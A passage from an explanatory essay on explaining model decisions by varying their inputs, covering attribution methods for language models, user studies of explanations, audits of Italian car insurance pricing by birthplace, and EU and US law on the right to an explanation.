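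Their other savings are approximations. They remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. The effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences. They also use a smaller model in place of the large one to score answers. For answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.88. Small models from other families did somewhat worse.

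Together these savings made the calculation more than 300 times as fast. On one dataset, agreement with the sentences that people had marked as important dropped by only 10 per cent compared with the exact method. Liu and colleagues report that their approximations match these human judgements better than they match the large model's own scores, which is a reason for caution because an explanation is supposed to describe the model. A correlation of 0.88 over many sentences also doesn't guarantee that the small model used the same sentence as the large one for a particular answer.

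Removing one sentence at a time still fails in cases like "1 OR 1", such as a text that states the same fact twice. Liu and colleagues therefore strongly recommend removing duplicates before the calculation.

Liu and colleagues also report matching the quality of ContextCite's scores with orders of magnitude less computation. But they judge quality by agreement with the effects of removing one sentence at a time, which is what their own method approximates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also test whether the scores predict the effect of removing many sentences at once, so Liu and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle which explanation is better.

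Finding interactions takes many more queries. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the praise comes from the two together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for such combinations directly. A text of 100 words contains about 75 million sets of five words, far too many to test. They assume that only a few combinations matter and hide words in patterns based on error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. The number of queries is approximately

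C · 2ᵇ · t · log(n)

where n is the number of words. The other three numbers are settings, for which they use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. Because of the logarithm, going from 100 words to 1,000 raises the cost by only half.

Kang and colleagues' method reproduced the models' outputs on partly hidden texts up to 20 per cent better than methods that score words separately. They warn that it can fail if many combinations of words matter, and that it may still need too many queries for many uses. Butler and colleagues put the number of queries at about 20,000 for 100 features.

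Butler and colleagues cut this roughly tenfold without making the explanations less faithful. They noticed that important combinations tend to contain smaller important ones. In two tasks, when they dropped one feature from an important combination, the remaining features also formed an important combination more than 80 per cent of the time. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so they trained a set of them to predict the language model's output from which words were hidden, and read the important combinations off the trees.

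The method reduced time by less than it reduced queries. It was about three times as fast for a small model that classifies film reviews and about five times as fast for a larger one that matches images to captions. Training the trees also takes time, so the method is most useful when each query is slow. It works less well when large combinations matter but the smaller ones inside them don't. This would happen if an output depended only on whether an odd number of five particular words was present, which is unlikely with ordinary film reviews.

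*MaxShapley* (2025) is about search engines whose answers draw on several sources. A standard Shapley calculation has a language model judge a new answer for each subset of the sources. *MaxShapley* instead splits the original answer into key points, has a language model score how well each source supports each point, and calculates the Shapley values from those scores. In tests with GPT-4.1 nano, this gave better attributions than the other methods for the number of tokens used, though all the Shapley methods did worse on MS-MARCO, one of the test datasets.

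However, a source can support a statement that the model would have made without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support an answer from sources that caused it, and MaxShapley's scores seem to measure support. The scores may be a good basis for paying publishers, but they are weaker evidence of why the model gave its answer.

Randomness can also increase the number of queries needed, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares ways of handling this. Storing the first answer for each combination of inputs and reusing it saves queries, but can make the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging several answers gives steadier scores, but asking each question ten times turns 200 queries into 2,000.

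### The work that people do

A short program can make all the queries, but someone who knows what the features mean and how they are related has to decide which changes make sense. "Moderately difficult" is therefore still a fair description of the method.

The analyst first needs a plausible range for each feature. If the analyst uses the smallest and largest values in the data, one unusual case can set the limits, as the past applicant with a debt of 100 did. Bachoc and colleagues instead use the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. But a value that is common among all applicants can still be impossible for a particular one, such as 25 years in a job for a 22-year-old.

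Some features also constrain each other. Suppose the lender's model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. If the analyst raises the income and leaves the ratio alone, the three values are inconsistent, and the model's output explains very little. A program can recalculate the ratio, but only if somebody has noticed the problem and written the rule.

Deciding which features should move together is harder. The response curve for the rejected loan applicant showed that an income of 46 thousand would be enough for approval. But if the applicant gets the raise by changing employers, their two years in the job drop to zero. The invented lender's formula then gives a score of 54, which is still a rejection, and the applicant would need an income of 50 thousand to be approved. Checking this takes only one extra query, but the analyst first has to notice that a raise could also change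 the time in the job.

With text, the analyst has to decide what counts as a change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences, while Kang and colleagues replace words with a placeholder. Deleting "never" from the review leaves "Her acting fails to impress", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, whereas a placeholder leaves a gap that ordinary reviews don't contain. The analyst also has to choose the size of the pieces. For unstructured text, Liu and colleagues suggest grouping about ten sentences before testing them one by one.

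Reading the results can take far longer than producing them. A person can look through 20 response curves in a few minutes. A small model can calculate the 190 plots for all pairs of features in 19 seconds, but at a minute each, a person needs more than three hours to read them. Butler and colleagues found that they could keep about 200 combinations of features and lose almost no faithfulness. A computer can easily handle that many, but the list is too long to expect a patient or loan applicant to read. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and call for better ways to display them.

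An outsider may have to enter each query by hand. If filling in a lender's online form takes five minutes, 200 queries take nearly 17 hours, however fast the model is.

Someone still has to interpret even a short list of interactions. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. Using their method, they found that both uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed it towards that answer. They suggest that the model may have learned the original puzzle too closely. This is a sensible guess, but the method identified only the four words, not why they mattered. To test the guess, someone would have to rewrite the puzzle without the familiar words and query the model again.

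## Experiments with people who use the explanations

An explanation may not help a loan applicant even if the lender runs every query correctly and uses only plausible values. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving them to people and measuring the effects.

### What to measure

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Hase and Bansal test this in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an altered version. For example, a loan officer at the invented lender might see that the model rejected an applicant with a debt of 24 and two years in the job, then predict the decision for a debt of 20 and four years in the job.

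An officer who can predict the model's decisions may still not know when to overrule them. A separate test is whether people make better decisions with explanations than without them. A useful explanation should help the officer notice when the model is wrong.

The easiest method is to ask people about their satisfaction, trust or sense of understanding. Their answers are a poor guide to whether they can predict what the model will do or make good decisions.

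### Watching a decision flip

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, with different data and explanations, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. The students tried to predict the outputs of neural networks. Some networks judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and others used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

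The explanation closest to feature extrapolation was called Decision Boundary. A program altered the case at random until it found versions that got the opposite decision, and chose the one with the fewest changes. The student then saw the changes one after another, with the model's score after each, until the decision flipped.

Other students saw LIME's weights for the most important features, or an Anchor, a short rule that almost guarantees the same prediction. A Prototype explanation showed the stored example most similar to the input, and a Composite explanation combined all four methods.

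Each student made predictions before seeing any explanations, then predicted the same cases again with the explanations. The networks were right on half of the cases, so students couldn't do well just by working out the true answer. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The two pairs of columns split the same answers in different ways.

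| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
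| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Watching the decision flip made no significant difference in any column. It should help most on altered cases, where the gain was 2.5 points, with an interval from about −9 to +14. The sample was too small to rule out a large benefit or real harm.

Two of the 20 comparisons, LIME on census data and Prototype on altered cases, passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. The Prototype result also helps little in explaining an existing model, because the prototypes were part of a network that Hase and Bansal had built to work with them.

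One of their examples suggests why seeing a rating flip may not help. The model gave a positive rating to a review that called a film "bittersweet, simple in form but rich with human events". The Decision Boundary explanation changed "bittersweet" to "sappy", "form" to "link" and "rich" to "unique", which turned the rating negative. The students then had to predict the rating of another version, with "teary" for "bittersweet", "vibrant" for "rich" and "devoid" for "human". The model rated this version negative too, but across all the explanation methods only 7 of 13 answers were right. A student who knows one set of changes that flips the rating can't tell which of those changes mattered, or whether a different set will flip it too.

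### Letting people choose the changes

People may learn more when they change the inputs themselves. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* with 199 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants had to understand a linear model that used 15 attributes to sort applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. The model was trained on 100 invented applicants whom two of the researchers had graded.

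Some participants could change any attribute and watch the decision update, while others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half of each group also saw a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone then took a quiz of 12 questions. One asked whether an applicant would gain more from raising their verbal test score from 150 to 165 or from raising their quantitative score by the same amount. Anyone would guess that better grades help, so Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three attributes and asked what effect raising them would have. These averages follow from the paper's regression results:

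| What participants saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable inputs | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable inputs and bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

This is the best evidence here that feature extrapolation helps people understand a model. Participants who could only change inputs did better than those who saw the model's weights but couldn't change anything. Cheng and colleagues report that people with adjustable inputs answered 2.06 more questions correctly and took 4.75 minutes longer, but the baseline for both figures appears to include the control group. Comparing the groups directly gives about 1.6 questions and 4.3 minutes. Cheng and colleagues also write that all four interfaces improved understanding, though the gain from fixed applicants alone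 was not statistically significant.

Participants decided how long to spend, so some of the benefit may have come from thinking about the model for longer. The paper also describes the minutes as time spent using the interfaces to answer the quiz. If participants could still change inputs during the quiz, some may have looked up answers instead of learning how the model worked. A loan officer with the tool could also look up answers, but a rejected applicant who gets a letter couldn't.

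A linear model is also the easiest kind to explore by changing inputs, because its features don't interact. What a participant learns about the effect of a test score from one applicant holds for all the others.

The interfaces made no difference to trust. One participant thought the algorithm was probably reliable but was uneasy about a machine making the final decision, and another wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person. People can object to automated decisions for reasons unrelated to how well they understand the model.

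### Counterfactuals about numbers and categories

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested counterfactual explanations with 127 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether an app would judge a person to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, minutes spent drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty.

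In the training phase, each participant judged 40 people and saw the right answer after each one. The counterfactual group also read how a different value would have changed the result, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 more people without explanations or feedback.

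Over both phases, the counterfactual group got 63.6 per cent right, the causal group 61.4 per cent and the control group 59.0 per cent. Half of the people they judged were over the limit, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50 per cent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant, and it was about two more correct answers out of 40. Warren later ran two more experiments, with 136 and 211 participants, and again found that counterfactuals helped but were only slightly better than causal explanations.

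The benefit was small because an extra drink matters more for a light person than for a heavy one, so a sentence about John's drinks doesn't apply directly to somebody else. To use it, a participant has to remember it along with sentences about other people and combine them all.

Participants also did better on the two categorical features, gender and stomach fullness, than on the three continuous ones. Between training and testing, their accuracy improved only on the two categorical features. It improved whichever explanation they read, so the gain seems to have come from practice. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values a feature can take matters more than its type. The materials contained 60 different drinking times and 36 different weights, but only two genders.

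They suggest that people may understand advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" more easily than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. That seems plausible for someone who wants to learn how a model works. But an applicant who only needs to know the target is better off with the number, since "good" doesn't specify what score they need.

### Why feeling informed is not enough

Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The Composite explanation got some of the highest ratings, yet on census data it improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

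Warren and colleagues review a study in which people used a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Those who saw rules contrasting the recommendation with an alternative reported better understanding than people who saw no explanations. But they were no better at predicting the right dose, and both groups tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

People can also underrate what they know. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the bar chart raised quiz scores but not people's sense of understanding. Graduates also scored about one question higher without feeling that they understood the model better. Technically literate participants felt that they understood it better but did not score higher.

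Warren and colleagues connect such results to the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well we understand what causes familiar things. In their experiment, the causal group was the least satisfied and trusted the app least, although its predictions were no worse than the control group's. They also cite a study in which people seemed to prefer counterfactuals that changed three or four features, whereas methods for producing counterfactuals are often designed to change as few as possible. These preferences don't show which explanations teach people more.

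So a lender that picks its explanations by customer satisfaction could easily choose ones that teach applicants nothing. Interviews have a similar limit. *EUCA* used interviews and card sorting with 32 laypeople to find out which forms of explanation suited them. The findings are useful for designing an interface but can't establish that its users will understand the model.

### Better decisions

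Most research on whether explanations improve decisions concerns explanations in general, and the results are not encouraging. Paterakis and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 1,500 participants in which people who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong. People and the model together did better than the model alone, but that comparison doesn't show whether the explanations contributed.

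If explanations raised loan officers' acceptance of right and wrong recommendations by the same amount, their decisions might well improve on average, because the model is usually right. But the lender presumably employs the officers to catch the model's mistakes, and they would catch fewer of them.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (AIhub, 2023) describes tests of popular explanation methods on the real tasks that had motivated the methods. The researchers concluded that the methods did not improve people's performance, and suggested giving people other information relevant to the task instead of only trying to explain the model. *Position* (2026), a position paper on the foundations of explainability research, reports that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate and then discard them.

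These findings cover general-purpose methods. A what-if tool built for one particular decision might do better, but its makers would have to show that it does.

### How good the evidence is

Most papers on explanation methods don't test the explanations with people. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), only 0.7 per cent provide empirical evidence that people can understand the explanations. Testing may be somewhat more common in work on counterfactuals, since a review that Warren and colleagues cite found some user testing in 21 per cent of 117 papers. Only about 7 per cent tested the specific properties claimed for their method.

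Many researchers instead calculate how accurately an explanation reflects the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumes people will understand a more correct explanation better. They add that earlier experiments had not tested this assumption at controlled levels of correctness.

Existing user studies are often weak. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that explainable AI cannot advance without better ones. They analysed 607 papers with user studies and found that most lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no useful information, for example "the model rejected you after considering your details". Without one, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the content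 of an explanation or just to getting one.

The three prediction experiments described above all had baselines, which makes them better than most by this standard. But Pičulin and colleagues also complain that participants and settings rarely resemble real ones, and this applies to all three. No participant's own loan, university place or driving licence was at stake. An affected person might study an explanation far more carefully than a crowdworker, or might be too upset to take it in, so it isn't obvious which way the results would change.

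The participants also got much more practice than a rejected applicant would. Warren and colleagues' participants saw 40 explained decisions in about half an hour, while an applicant usually sees one. If seeing 40 counterfactuals leads to about two extra correct answers, an applicant probably learns very little from one about how the model treats other people. None of the experiments tested whether participants remembered anything a week later.

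Two of the three studies used models simple enough to write as a short formula. Only Hase and Bansal used neural networks, which most need explaining, and they found the weakest evidence of a benefit. Their study also had far fewer participants than the other two, so the complexity of the models may not be the reason.

### Benefits for the four purposes

These experiments directly demonstrate a benefit for only one of the four purposes, understanding a model. The benefit was modest, and both clear results came from simple models.

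Warren and colleagues cite research in which explanations of how an input would have to change helped people spot unfair treatment in individual cases better than other kinds of explanation did. This is encouraging for auditing, but the same explanations also made people judge the system as fairer overall, which an auditor should be wary of. Success with individual cases also doesn't show that people can find a proxy such as a postcode, because that requires comparing many applicants.

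None of the three experiments asked developers to find faults in a model, so they provide no evidence about debugging.

There is also little evidence that telling people what would change a decision helps them change it. One query can confirm that the advice is correct, but finding out whether applicants can act on it requires studying applicants. Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked participants which improvement would help an applicant most, but they reported only total quiz scores, and nobody had to make the improvement. A proper test would give counterfactuals to some rejected applicants and not to others, then count how many in each group later got a loan.

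## Audits of deployed systems and the law on explanations

Italian car insurers ask drivers for their gender and place of birth. EU law forbids insurers from using gender to set premiums, and Italy's insurance supervisor has asked them not to use country of birth. An outsider can check whether they comply by filling in the form on a price comparison website twice, changing only one answer, and comparing the quotes.

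### An audit of Italian car insurance

Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, did this on a large scale. They combined two genders, six birthplaces, three ages, three cities of residence, two cars, two annual mileages and six levels of claims history. This gave 2,592 profiles, but 18-year-olds may not drive the more powerful car, which left 2,160. Every driver was employed, single and childless.

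Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to the driver, because insurers update their models and a website may show different versions to different visitors. Fabris and colleagues therefore ran each group of 12 profiles that differed only in gender and birthplace one after another, in random order. They meant to repeat the first query at the end of each group to see how much the quotes for identical queries differed, but because of a design mistake they did so in only 71 of the 180 groups.

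They collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies over 17 days in July 2020. For each pair of profiles that differed in only one of the two attributes, they subtracted one price from the other. The last two columns of the table use the average of the five cheapest quotes.

| Comparison | Median difference, cheapest quote | Median difference, five cheapest | Pairs within €5 | Range of the middle 90% |
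|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome, not Milan | +€10 | +€7 | 5% | −€202 to +€240 |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | +€27 | +€53 | 6% | −€50 to +€331 |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | +€17 | +€39 | 9% | −€86 to +€225 |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | +€57 | +€84 | 5% | −€48 to +€521 |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | +€56 | +€78 | 6% | −€60 to +€437 |
| Female, not male | €0 | €0 | 39% | −€173 to +€187 |
| Identical profiles | €0 | €0 | 89% | −€6 to +€11 |

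Drivers born in Milan usually paid less than otherwise identical drivers born anywhere else. Gender had a median effect of zero, but changing it moved the price by more than €5 in 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 11 per cent for identical profiles. Some women paid more than the matching man and others paid less, so, as with the depression patients, these differences don't show in the average.

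The largest gender differences in price may have little to do with any insurer's formula. In the 5 per cent of pairs where the man's cheapest quote was furthest below the woman's, the company that offered him that quote was missing from her results 84 per cent of the time. An 18-year-old also saw fewer quotes on average than a 32-year-old (7.1 against 9.8), and one company always appeared for residents of Rome and Milan but only 26 per cent of the time for residents of Naples. An auditor who recorded only the prices of the companies that replied would have missed these differences in who received quotes.

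Fabris and colleagues ran 288 of the profiles on one insurer's own site that December to find out whether the website or the insurers caused the differences, and they found the same pattern. Drivers born in Ghana or Laos paid a median of €213 more than those born in Milan, and the difference was at least €1,116 in one pair in twenty.

On that site, the figures for Ghana and Laos were identical. About 50,000 Ghanaian citizens and 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy at the time, so the insurer is very unlikely to have learned how Laotians drive from its own claims data. The match suggests it applied one surcharge to both countries, and perhaps to everyone born outside the EU.

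An insurer once told Italy's anti-discrimination office that it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where a driver got their licence. Fabris and colleagues could rule out this explanation for the company they checked. Its form asked when the driver had arrived in Italy, and they entered a year two years before the driver got the licence, implying that it was issued in Italy.

### What the price differences establish

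Fabris and colleagues tested the insurers against a criterion called fairness through unawareness, which fits the Italian and EU rules closely. If s is the protected attribute and x stands for everything else on the form, a model meets the criterion when

f(s, x) = f(s′, x)

for every s, s′ and x. One-at-a-time variation tests this directly. A single pair of different prices is enough to refute it, once the auditor has ruled out noise. No number of equal prices can prove it, since the model might still treat some untested profile differently.

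The audit is therefore strong evidence that birthplace and gender directly affected the quotes people saw. Four of the nine companies didn't appear to use either attribute, so insurers can evidently do business without them. The audit doesn't show how much Italian drivers overpaid in total, because an 18-year-old with the worst possible claims history and a much more typical driver count equally in its figures. Fabris and colleagues did not try to estimate the wider harm.

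A journalist repeated the method for AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* and found that prices at four insurers, Genertel, Mps, Quixa and Con.Te, changed with birthplace. Genertel denied using place of birth and objected that unreal data produce an unreal profile, which its system may price differently. This is the same objection to extrapolation that came up in the simulations, and it would be valid if the profiles had been absurd. The researchers replied that their profiles were plausible, and that the objection implies that an insurer gives invalid quotes to any real driver who isn't yet in its database.

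Mps instead said that people who live away from their birthplace drive less and on quieter roads, so they cost less to insure. That may be true of its own customers, but it can't explain the pattern across the market. Foreign-born drivers in Italy all live away from their birthplace, so by this reasoning they should have got a discount.

### The same test four years later

*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries and more attributes. The website blocked automatic collection, so the researchers entered some queries by hand and dropped several values that the first audit had included. Identical profiles got prices within €5 of each other 98 per cent of the time. The medians below again use the average of the five cheapest quotes.

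| Change | Median difference |
|---|---|
| Born in Morocco, not Milan | +€252 |
| Born in China, not Milan | +€128 |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | +€113 |
| Born in Rome, not Milan | +€2 |
| Female, not male | €0 |
| Lives in Naples, not Milan | +€278 |
| Aged 25, not 32 | +€211 |
| No qualifications, not a master's degree | +€99 |
| Looking for work, not employed | +€22 |

The surcharge for being born in Naples was about twice as large as in 2020. The two audits used different profiles and different sets of companies, so this difference isn't reliable evidence of a trend. In both audits, birthplace still affected prices, years after the regulators had asked insurers to stop using it.

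The new attributes are harder to interpret. Rondina and colleagues suggest that education, job and marital status may be proxies for age, since younger drivers have more accidents. But the form already asks for age, and the profiles in each pair had the same age, so an insurer would have little need for a proxy. The queries show that education affects the price, but not why. It seems more likely to stand in for something the form doesn't ask about, such as income.

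They also can't show whether a difference is justified. Rondina and colleagues point out that Milan had more road accidents than Naples in 2022, and more deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, yet residents of Naples paid far more. This makes the surcharge look suspicious, but an insurer could answer that its costs depend on the number and size of claims, and nobody can check that answer by filling in forms.

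### When the forbidden feature has a proxy

These auditors had advantages that most lack. The protected attribute was a box on the form with only a few possible answers, so outsiders could change it. The rules forbade its direct use, so the auditors didn't need to show that the resulting prices were unfair in any other way. Tests that change the name on a CV and ask a language model to rate the candidate are less direct, since a name only suggests somebody's sex or ethnicity.

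Italian insurance forms don't ask about race or ethnicity. A model that never receives an attribute satisfies fairness through unawareness for that attribute, regardless of how its prices affect the people concerned.

Changing one input at a time can miss a difference between groups even when the attribute is on the application form. Suppose an insurer charges €400, plus €200 for a large engine, and ignores gender. If 60 per cent of the men it insures and 20 per cent of the women have large engines, men pay an average of €520 and women €440. Changing the gender on any application leaves the price unchanged, so the test finds no effect, although men pay €80 more on average.

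In this example the insurer has probably done nothing illegal. Fabris and colleagues report that official EU guidelines specifically allow prices to depend on engine size, even if men drive cars with more powerful engines. But the test would give the same result if the insurer had chosen the engine surcharge to charge men more. The same is true if the proxy were a postcode and the group an ethnic minority, in which case many people would be much less willing to accept the price difference.

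An auditor who suspects a particular proxy can change the proxy instead. Fabris and colleagues describe an American study from 2007 in which Ong and Stoll collected 836 car insurance quotes and varied only the ZIP code. Prices were higher in neighbourhoods with more poor or Black residents, even after Ong and Stoll accounted for risk factors. An earlier study of Missouri, which looked at insurers' profits rather than individual quotes, had found no evidence of racial discrimination.

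In addition to queries, Ong and Stoll needed to know who lives in each ZIP code and to decide which differences in risk justify a higher price. People can reasonably disagree about that decision, so an audit of proxies is much easier to dispute than one that finds two prices for the same driver.

Occupation, postcode and type of car might each be a weak proxy for ethnicity but together be a strong one. Changing any one of them would change the price only slightly, and to see the effect on a group, the auditor would have to know how the three occur together in real people.

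Measuring a proxy requires data on the protected attribute itself, which companies often avoid collecting for legal reasons. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes this easier by letting companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and other data won't do. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This helps companies examine their own models, but outside auditors still have only the form to work with.

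### The refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, wanted to know why, and the data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her. The company argued that its method was a trade secret.

The company had told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although she had just been refused a contract because her credit standing was too low. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the company disclosed nothing more and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what she was entitled to.

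The dispute was about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted CK to get her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data lead to the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer. With the formula and the ranges, CK could have drawn her own response curves without sending the company any queries.

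The Court's judgment of February 2025, by contrast, recognised a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the explanation must be concise and in plain language, because its main purpose is to let them contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from giving a proper explanation.

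The Court then came close to endorsing feature extrapolation. It said that the Viennese court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. But this statement leaves the decision to that court, concerns only profiling of this kind, and doesn't appear in the formal ruling at the end of the judgment, so a company that sends every rejected customer one counterfactual can't be sure that a court will accept it.

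The sentence also doesn't specify how much variation a company must describe. The invented lender could tell its applicant that "an income of 46 would have been enough", show a full income curve, or list all the combinations of debt and time in the job that lead to approval. Each describes variation that leads to a different result, but they differ a lot in usefulness, and the judgment gives no rule for choosing between them.

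The words "actually applied" may matter more in practice. If the Viennese court finds that the real assessment differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the real one. A counterfactual calculated with a simplified or newer model wouldn't meet this requirement. CK would have trouble noticing the substitution, because she can't query the company's system the way the Italian researchers could query the insurers'.

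The Court held that a company can't refuse an explanation simply by claiming trade secrets. It must show the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did.

### The AI Act and American credit law

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on a high-risk AI system's output. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The GDPR right in CK's case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 could help an applicant whom a loan officer rejected after looking at a score.

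It is less clear when anyone can use the right to an explanation under Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendments, explains that this general date still stands and that the Omnibus postponed only particular obligations. Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were. For uses such as credit assessment, those rules now apply only from 2 December 2027.

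An applicant could argue that the right already exists, and a lender could reply that no credit model is legally high-risk yet. The lender's reading seems at least as natural, but a court would have to settle the question. Article 86 wouldn't have helped the Italian drivers either way, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes life and health insurance but not car insurance.

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against them, or what value would have been enough, so the rejection letter may contain no counterfactual.

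The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that a lender using a scoring system can pick the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Both methods are attributions, but with different baselines. As with the Shapley values earlier, the choice of baseline can change which factor comes first.

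The commentary's method also assumes that each factor has its own points. The invented lender takes 8 points from the applicant because their debt of 24 exceeds half their income of 40, so the reason could be too much debt or too little income. The regulation's sample form has a phrase that covers both, "excessive obligations in relation to income". A large neural network can contain interactions among dozens of features for which no such phrase exists, and the lender still has to name a few reasons.

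### Lawful answers and complete ones

A company can satisfy the law without explaining most of what its model does. The table gives four answers the invented lender could send the rejected applicant.

| Answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Your income is too low and you haven't been in your job long enough" | How much of either would be enough, and that owing less would help |
| "We would have approved you with an income of 46" | Every route that involves debt or time in the job |
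| Response curves for all three features | Every route that requires two changes |
| The formula and the applicant's data | Nothing about the score, but the applicant has to work out what to do |

The first answer resembles an American refusal letter, and the second is the kind of statement that the Court of Justice thought might be enough for CK. The fourth is complete, but with a more complicated model it is the kind of answer that the Court rejected as an explanation to a customer. So a complete explanation can be legally insufficient. This is reasonable because a person who wants to contest a decision needs a short answer they can understand, and most people would get little from several pages of algebra.

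None of the four answers tells the applicant whether the model is fair or why the lender chose it. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, in guidance written with the Alan Turing Institute, lists six kinds of explanation that people may need: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data the system used, and how the organisation checked the system's fairness, its safety and performance, and its impact. Changing inputs can supply reasons and some evidence about fairness, but it can't show whom an applicant should complain to. The guidance also warns that correlated or interacting features can make partial dependence misleading.

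Bank supervisors need to know more than a customer does, because they are responsible for how a model behaves across all its decisions. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human. It warns that a lack of explainability poses significant challenges for banks and regulators. The Swiss financial supervisor FINMA has made explainability one of its key points for banks that use AI, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*, a legal commentary on the paper. In the commentary, explainability covers both how a system works and why it produced a particular result. A counterfactual letter addresses only the second, so a bank that has a lawful letter for every rejected customer may still be unable to tell its supervisor how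 the model works.

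## Tests on language models

Suppose the invented lender drops its scoring formula and gives each applicant's letter to a language model, which answers "approve" or "reject" and writes a paragraph of reasons. An analyst can still change something in the letter and run the model again, but it is harder to tell exactly what the edit changed and whether it caused any change in the answer. The analyst can also check the model's written reasons against the results.

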